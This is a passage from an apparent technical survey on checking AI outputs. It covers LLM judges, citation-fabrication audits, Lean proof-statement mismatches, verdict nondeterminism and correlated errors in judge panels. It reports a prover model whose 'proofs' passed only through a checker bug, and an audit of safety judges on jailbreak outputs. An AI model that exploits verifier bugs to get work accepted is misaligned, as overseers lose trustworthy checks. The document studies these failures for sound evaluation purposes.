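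On the hard set, the balanced accuracy of the twelve judges ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3, which corresponds to a Youden index between 0.11 and 0.70. (Gupta and Joshi give the number of judges as 18, but that is the total for both sets.) The method favours o3, which helped to set the labels as an arbiter. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not an arbiter, scored 83.04%. When people labelled a sample of 160 items from both sets, they agreed with the benchmark's labels on 85.0% of them. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 85%, so the best judges are close to the limit of what this benchmark can measure.

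The table gives accuracy by type of criterion, in per cent, for the four judges that took both sets.

| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limit | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Format and structure | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| Order of items | 80.0 | 94.7 | 61.3 | 89.3 |
| Style and tone | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Role or persona | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
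| All types | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

GPT-4o was much better at judging tone than at checking the order of items, although code can often check order and can't check tone. The two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and o3-mini, did better on order and quantity but still misjudged more than 10% of quantity limits. A program that counts words makes no such mistakes once its author has decided what to count. Some of the disputed items may depend on what should be counted, which a program would not settle. Pan and colleagues suggest rule-based checks for format.

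Both sets contain only criteria on which strong models had disagreed, so these figures overstate the errors to expect in ordinary use. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for a weak judge on a less selective sample, measured against the verdicts of a panel of frontier models. The judge had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics.

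For criteria that do need a model, accuracy depends a lot on how the model is prompted. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when it judged a whole checklist at once without writing out its reasons, and 82.2% when it judged each criterion separately and reasoned first. The second method costs more because it needs one call per criterion and more output. Pan and colleagues also had three judges score the same responses from one small model. With the whole checklist and no reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave the small model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. With separate criteria and reasoning, the three judges' scores lay between 62% and 74%, which is still a wide enough range to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

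### Whether a cited source exists

A program can check whether a cited source exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their program extracted the title of each reference, searched two large bibliographic databases for a similar one, and found a match for 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, and the share without a match fell to 1.54%. Finally, the program searched Google Scholar for the references still unmatched.

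Some real references fail every search, so Zhao and colleagues do not call any single reference invented. They treat the failure rate before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, as the program's error rate and attribute the increase since then to language models. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If those trends lasted to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method assumes that the program's error rate on real references stayed the same. If authors now cite more blog posts and software pages that the filter misses, the increase would include those too.

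*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows that a citation-checking program can report real references as missing. İlter first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found, then withdrew the figure after a reader's question. The original program read the references from PDF files. It often lost the spaces between words, joined the text that followed to the end of an identifier, and then failed to find the resulting string. İlter traced 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms to entries in the papers' source files, and none of the 731 was fabricated.

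The second audit read the source files directly and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The automatic lookup was poor at detecting them. It flagged 49 references as not found or as carrying another work's identifier, but only five of those were fabricated. The other eight fabrications had titles close enough to real ones to count as partial matches. The lookup wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the real references, but these made up 90% of the flags because real references are so much more common than fabricated ones.

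Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites *Self-Refine* with the correct arXiv identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only checks whether the identifier resolves would accept it. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the others by reading the entries, with help from Claude. A lookup should therefore compare the title, authors, venue and identifier with a single record, and someone should read any entry that matches only in part.

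Counts of invented references vary widely with the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues that found 4,046 fabricated citations in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers containing one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* count is probably lower partly because that study checked references that had a DOI or a PubMed identifier, which invented references may often lack. In both studies, the problem is growing quickly. Zhao and colleagues also followed bioRxiv preprints to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

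### Whether the source supports the claim

All three audits check only whether a cited paper exists, so a real paper passes even if it contradicts the sentence that cites it. To judge whether a source supports a claim, a verifier needs the source's text. It then has to find the relevant passage and decide whether the claim follows from it, which is the same task as checking a summary against the document it summarises.

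A program can do part of this work by confirming that each quotation appears word for word in the source and listing every name and number in the summary that the source lacks. A quotation missing from the source is good grounds for rejection, but a missing number is weaker evidence, because the source may give "37 of 412" where the summary gives 9%. The program should pass such cases to a judge. The judge also has to check claims whose words and numbers all match, since a summary can drop a "not", turn a correlation into a cause, or extend a result from one group of patients to everyone.

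Published audits of mathematical benchmarks provide measurements for one comparison of this kind. They check a problem's translation into a formal language against the original in ordinary language.

### What a proof checker leaves open

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a formal proof, but it has no access to the problem that the formal statement is supposed to express. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, illustrates the gap with Fermat's Last Theorem. The faulty version states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

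$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

This statement is false, although it looks right and compiles in Lean. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The real theorem requires $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such defects in five benchmarks for theorem-proving models. They wrote programs that look for common mistakes, many of which come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is also 0, so a formula that looks correct can mean something other than what was intended. Another program searches for values that disprove a statement, and another for contradictory assumptions, which would make the theorem true regardless of its conclusion.

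The programs produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in all. Most findings are warnings that need a closer look, but 398 come with a mechanical proof that something is wrong. Neither number can be used as an error rate, because many of the versions are copies of one another and one benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398.

Such defects can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 statements with proven defects that could not be proved as written, so two proving models solved none of them. After the statements were corrected by hand, one model solved three and the other solved two. Elsewhere, a translation made a problem easier by leaving out part of it, and correcting statements of that kind in another benchmark lowered the scores.

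These programs can't detect whether a translation has left out a condition, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues also tried language models as judges. They gave GPT-5.2 the original problem and the Lean statement for 92 problems and asked about six types of error for each, making 552 questions. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. These figures and its accuracy of 54.6% imply that it raised a false alarm in roughly half of the cases without an error. A judge like this can reduce the number of statements that human experts have to check, but it can't decide alone which ones to throw out. It did worst on errors in the original problem, followed by mistranslated goals and premises, and finding either kind requires understanding the mathematics. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and newer models may well do better.

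The same gap affects real answers and research papers. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper.

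Even when the statement is right, Lean checks only the proof in the code, which may differ from the proof in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0$ for $x \ge -1$, and asked for that proof in Lean. The wrong proof factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial is 1. The model used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid Lean proof, so the successful check did not show that the original proof was correct.

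Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the written proof needs ordinary peer review because a reader may want to reuse the lemma with four derivatives, which the code does not prove.

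### How the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, too much code for any person to review. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean and Mathlib communities published a day later, explains that people needed to judge only the statement being proved. That statement is a short definition in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

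Programs did the rest. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records the results of each check:

- All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition.
- The proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- A comparison tool confirmed that the theorem proved was Mathlib's statement. The communities later confirmed this with a second tool.
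- Several independently written proof checkers accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

Some checkers returned no verdict at first. Older versions of two of them did not support one type of definition in the proof, and a third ran out of steps on five modules until Sutherland raised its limit. The log correctly records these as gaps in coverage, not rejections.

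The communities used several checkers because a proof checker can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a definition. A week-old version of the independent checker nanoda also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. Independent checkers help only if they are up to date, and even then different bugs can lead two checkers to accept the same false proof.

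One response was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. The guarantee does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, so the Lean developers also produced a version in Rust, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to occur in both. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner, who led that work, reports not yet having seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues report three "proofs" by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed only because of a bug outside the kernel, which suggests that training can lead a model to such bugs without anyone asking it to exploit them.

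Better checkers do not make a long statement easier to judge. In the autumn of 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the exceptional groups. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. That is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, like the zero in Fermat's theorem, but a mistake that weakened the statement would have made it easier to prove.

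## Why the same verifier can give different verdicts

A formal proof checker returns the same verdict every time it checks the same file. A learned verifier may not, even if the question, the answer and the key are the same. Running the verifier several times will usually expose a random mistake. But if the false positives in the running example are a fixed fifth of wrong outputs that always pass, more runs won't expose them. A single pass over a test set isn't enough to distinguish random mistakes from consistent ones.

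### Sampling from the model's output

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software draws one token at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a discriminative verifier gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2 at temperature 1. It then accepts the output in 80% of runs. At temperature 0.5 it accepts in 94%, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so it should accept every time. A generative verifier draws hundreds of tokens before its verdict, and one early draw can lead the whole examination to a different conclusion.

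In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate, the share of a question's runs that differed from its most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. All 50 verdicts agreed on about three in ten questions, but on 28% of questions the flip rate was above 20%. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes flips more likely, and shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so the flip rate also includes any effect of order.

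Averages over many items are much steadier than single verdicts. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three Claude models, five times each, at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time, yet no model's average moved by more than 0.0017. The same judge could be stable enough to rank models but too unstable to decide whether an agent may run a particular command.

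Lower temperatures reduce the variation. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's scores was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, but the responses were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

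### Why temperature zero is not enough

When no random draws remain, the verdict should be the same every time, but on hosted models it often isn't. Fixing the random seed doesn't help because a seed controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up thousands of products for each token. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch size determines how it divides up these sums. The same request can therefore produce slightly different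 token probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

The difference usually has no effect, but if the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks first, and all the later text depends on that token. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of one model. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

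When Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

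Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, which is fewer than three of the 30 questions. On MATH-500, the standard deviation was 1 point. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

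These tests counted changes in models' answers to problems. The same effect can occur in a verifier that reasons at length before its verdict, but a verifier that outputs a single word has only one token that can change.

Exact repeatability used to make models much slower to run. The deterministic modes of two popular serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, take between 1.6 and 10 times as long per token as the standard modes. Detent, which fixes only the choices that depend on the batch, takes at most 1.17 times as long when tuned to the expected load. A team that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore get repeatable verdicts with little slowdown, but users of a hosted model depend on what the provider offers.

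### Order, wording and updates

A verifier that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and showed them each pair in both orders. For 16 of the judges, they measured how often swapping the order changed the verdict. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. The rate for GPT-4o-mini on JudgeBench was 38%. They switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so those models may do better in normal use.

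Lowering the temperature does not remove this instability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models on comparing pairs of answers. On hard pairs, the smaller model's instability score was 0.38 at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Yagubyan's two judges still had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. Yagubyan attributes this to numerical effects on the server, but the order of the answers may also explain much of it. One question had a flip rate of 50%, which is what shuffling the answers would produce if the verdict depended only on their order.

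Changing the prompt can also change the verdict. Yagubyan tried a second prompt on ten questions with both judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. The second prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the wording alone may not explain the changes, and 20 cases are too few for a precise rate.

Finally, the model itself may change, unless the user runs downloaded weights. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without telling users, and describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026. They did not measure how much verdicts change over time. A user can measure this by rerunning the same few hundred items every week and comparing the new verdicts with the recorded ones.

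A deterministic check repeats its verdicts only if its users keep the program's version, libraries and settings fixed. Upgrading a parsing library can change verdicts as silently as a new model can, and so can changing a setting, as Xin's audit of Math-Verify showed. Gupta and Joshi report that the answer-extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Time limits can also change verdicts, because a symbolic comparison that finishes on a fast machine may time out on a busy one. If the program is kept fixed, though, anyone can reproduce an old verdict and find the rule that caused it.

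### How to measure repeatability

The basic test is to run the verifier $k$ times on each item with nothing changed and calculate each item's flip rate. The runs must be separate calls with response caching turned off, since a cache would return the first verdict every time. Spreading the calls over different hours lets the server load vary. Swapped orders and reworded prompts need separate tests so that their effects aren't confused with random variation.

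A flip rate is easy to misread. If a verifier accepts an item in 80% of runs, its flip rate is 20%, but two new runs will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Yagubyan therefore confuses the two quantities in saying that one in seven verdicts would change on a second run. The share of items with identical verdicts in all runs is also misleading unless the number of runs, $k$, is given. An item that passes 90% of the time has a 59% chance of getting identical verdicts in five runs, but a 35% chance in ten.

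Raw agreement also depends on how often the verifier accepts. One that ignored its input and accepted 95% of outputs at random would agree with itself in 90.5% of pairs of runs. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For the random verifier, both are 0.905 and kappa is 0. If a verifier agrees with itself 95% of the time, kappa is 0.90 when it accepts half of the items, but only 0.47 when it accepts 95% of them. For more than two runs there are generalisations such as Fleiss' kappa, which *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports next to the percentage of agreement.

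Percentage agreement and kappa are comparable only when they cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's preferences in 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement. Chance can't explain all of the difference, because 84.9% agreement with three equally likely verdicts would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest is probably because the percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties.

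These figures don't measure accuracy, because a verifier can repeat the same wrong verdict. A program that compares strings, for example, will always reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the learned verifiers they tested on MT-Bench, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it favored one position, choosing whichever response was there in about 69% of comparisons, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was also among the lowest of the 21 judges, with a kappa of 0.29.

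### What repeated votes can correct

Suppose a verifier errs 20% of the time, independently on each run. The majority of five votes is wrong only if at least three are wrong, which has a probability of

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 \approx 0.058.$$

Five independent votes therefore reduce the error from 20% to about 6%. If the votes are fully correlated, so that all five are right or wrong together, the error stays at 20%. The table shows the false positive rates after voting of three verifiers that each have a rate of 20% on a single run.

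| How the verifier errs | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong output passes with probability 0.2 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| One fifth of wrong outputs always pass | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One third pass with probability 0.6, the others never | 20% | 22% | 23% | 24% |

Voting makes the last verifier worse because it favors the verdict the model gives more often, whether or not that verdict is right. Real verifiers combine all three patterns. Yagubyan calculated that the majority of 11 runs matches the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time, but for the least stable questions even 50 runs were not enough. This measures only how many runs the verdict takes to settle, because nobody checked whether the majority of 50 was right.

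Random errors are also a risk when users or agents can resubmit an output. If a wrong output has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Storing the first verdict and returning it for identical submissions prevents this, although a slightly edited output would still get a new verdict.

### Panels of different models

If different models make different mistakes, a panel of them can correct errors that repeated runs of one model cannot. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to deciding whether a source supports a claim. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

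Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes for a panel of $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

The average of the nine votes is about as noisy as the average of two independent votes. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the effective number of independent votes above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6.

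The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94% of items. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, a test of preferences between responses, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although finding the best judge takes labelled data. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation between them to 0.456.

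Some of this correlation may come from the labels, because people disagreed about many of these items and the nine models may share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so a current panel needs to be measured separately. The formula describes average correlation and doesn't limit how large a panel's error can be in the worst case.

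Kohli tried two ways of weighting the judges' votes, one based on each judge's accuracy and one using a standard method that estimates error rates without labels. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to separate quality from the biases that judges share. It models each score as a mixture of the response's true quality and hidden influences, such as length, that affect several judges. The method starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges varies together after allowing for the others. It splits this matrix into direct links between a few judges and a small number of hidden factors that affect many. It then takes the strongest factor to be quality and uses it to estimate each response's score. This needs no labelled answers, but if the strongest factor is a bias,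 the method will treat that bias as quality. A small set of responses with human ratings can guard against this.

With 11 to 20 small judges of up to 14 billion parameters, CARE-SVD, the version for numerical scores, had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets. Its largest reduction relative to majority voting was 26.8%, but on that dataset it improved on a plain average of the scores by 9%. On six datasets of yes-or-no labels and preferences, either CARE-SVD or the other version, CARE-Tensor, came first on five. CARE-SVD fell below majority voting on three, once by 8 points. CARE-Tensor beat both voting and averaging on all six, so it is the safer choice for accept-or-reject verdicts.

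Zhao, Shin and colleagues also gave the judges answers that were only a stock phrase. Majority voting accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did, but CARE-Tensor accepted "Solution" 37% of the time. Kohli, who did not test CARE, argues that no weighting can recover information the judges do not have. Both can be true, because CARE can remove a bias towards long answers if some judges lack it, but it can't correct a misreading that every judge shares.

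### Reading probabilities instead of one verdict

A sampled verdict discards information. Suppose a judge scores two solutions from 1 to 5. It gives solution A a 5 with probability 0.75, a 4 with probability 0.20 and a 3 with probability 0.05. For solution B, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The most probable score is 5 for both, so they tie, but their average scores, weighted by probability, are 4.70 for A and 4.45 for B.

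*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this expected score with a 20-point scale, repeated runs and separate criteria. Kwok and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. In each pair, one attempt had succeeded and the other had failed. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 26.7% of pairs, while the expected score never tied. The expected score ranked the successful attempt higher in 74.7% of pairs with one run and 77.5% with 16. One run using the expected score was about as accurate as 16 runs of the ordinary judge. Kwok and colleagues attribute the small gain from repetition to biases that recur in every run.

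They also scored one pair of attempts 100 times. The ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score 88 times and ranked them correctly the other 12. Breaking those ties with a coin flip would make it right about 56 times. The expected score ranked them correctly 69 times on the same five-point scale and 77 times on the 20-point scale. In the other 23 runs on the 20-point scale, it ranked the failed attempt higher, so the method removes ties but gets some of the resulting verdicts wrong.

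To test the method as a way of choosing answers, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. A random attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, the verifier's choice succeeded 86.5% of the time, and a perfect choice would have succeeded 92.1% of the time. The verifier achieved 38% of the possible gain over random choice, but it also used eight runs, three criteria and a tournament between the attempts, so the expected score accounts for only part of that improvement.

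For a verifier that outputs its verdict directly, reading the probabilities removes sampling variation. For one that reasons first, the probabilities still depend on the reasoning it sampled, which is why the 100 runs differed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that rounding also shifts the probabilities, so a score near the acceptance threshold can still fall on either side. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not offer. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for models that don't expose these probabilities.

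## Measuring a verifier's error rates before relying on it

Published error rates for learned verifiers differ too much between studies to carry over to a new task, so anyone who plans to rely on a verifier has to measure its error rates on the kind of output it will judge. This involves deciding what counts as correct, sampling outputs from the system, having people label them, calculating the error rates by category, and repeating the test when the system changes.

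### Deciding what counts as correct

The same verdict can be right under one standard and wrong under another. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reasoning matters as well as the answer, accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits models that judge whether a chatbot's output is harmful. Its labellers counted instructions for a harmful act as harmful even if they would fail in practice, because the audit was about compliance. A judge that counted only working instructions as harmful would disagree with some of those labels but could still be right by its own standard.

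It helps to write down the rule for what counts as correct, with borderline examples, before anyone sees the verifier's verdicts. Otherwise people may adjust the rule to match those verdicts.

### Sampling from the system that the verifier will judge

A verifier's false positive rate depends heavily on which model made the mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. With a false positive rate of 83%, Youden's index can't exceed 0.17, even if the verifier accepts every correct solution. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through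 to the end.

Outputs produced under attack can be even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* put 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four methods of getting past a model's refusals. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful. Four other judges then classified a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. On average, they did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, although earlier tests had found that such judges agree closely with people. One of them was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs to direct requests and on 58% of Gemma-27B's.

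Part of this drop comes from the sampling. Every harmless output in the test had already fooled StrongREJECT, and outputs that fool one judge often fool others, so a random sample of attack outputs would have been easier to judge. The four judges are also specialised models from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how a frontier model of late 2026 would perform. Still, it shows that agreement on ordinary outputs is weak evidence about optimised outputs.

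The sample should include outputs that the verifier rejected, since labels for accepted outputs alone are enough to calculate its precision but not either error rate. If the tester labels equal numbers of accepted and rejected outputs, they need to reweight the results. In the running example, the verifier accepts 550 outputs and rejects 450. Among 100 labelled outputs from each group, about 18 of the accepted ones and 89 of the rejected ones would be wrong. The raw counts give a false positive rate of 18/107, or 17%. Scaling the counts up to 550 and 450 outputs gives the true rate of 20%.

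### Having people label the sample

At least two people should label each output without seeing the verifier's verdict, and the record should include every label as well as the majority label. The labellers hired for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

Even if only 5% of labels are wrong, they can badly distort the estimate of a verifier's error rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, 5% of the labels are wrong at random, and the verifier is perfect. Then 140 outputs are labelled wrong, but 45 of those are correct and the verifier accepts them. Its measured false positive rate is 32%, although its true rate is zero. People should therefore recheck every case where the verifier and the label disagree, and a random sample of the cases where they agree, since checking only the disagreements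 biases the estimate in the verifier's favour.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreements between labellers that have no right answer, because more than one rating is reasonable. For example, everyone might think a comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic. If forced to choose, people may lean towards "not toxic" and a judge towards "toxic", and the judge then gets an error for a rating that nobody considers unreasonable. The paper's method uses every rating that a person finds reasonable, so labellers need a way to give more than one, or a "maybe" option. In a test where five commercial models rated the toxicity of online comments, the judge chosen by the usual comparison with a single label performed 34% worse than the one chosen by this method.

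### Using a stronger model as the oracle

Labelling is expensive, and many teams use a stronger model in place of people. This works badly if the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the verifier. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of wrong outputs that two models both accept as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2,$$

where $p_i$ is the false positive rate of model $i$, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' errors. Suppose the oracle accepts every correct output in the running example, but also 10% of the 500 wrong ones. It labels the remaining 450 as wrong. If its errors are independent of the verifier's, the verifier accepts 90 of those 450, and its measured false positive rate is the true 20%. At a correlation of 0.25, which is what Gorbett and colleagues found on average between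 models' text verdicts, both models accept 25 wrong outputs, and the measured rate is 75/450, or 17%. If the verifier shares all of the oracle's errors, it is 11%. Shared errors always make the verifier look better than it is.

Using a model from another company only partly reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also read verdicts from the internal activations of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activations were read another way. Greater capability doesn't solve the problem either, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models have more similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric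 Judges* (2026) found that the errors of two kinds of rubric judge stayed correlated when it used each vendor's higher tier. In Kohli's panel, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

### Reporting both error rates by category

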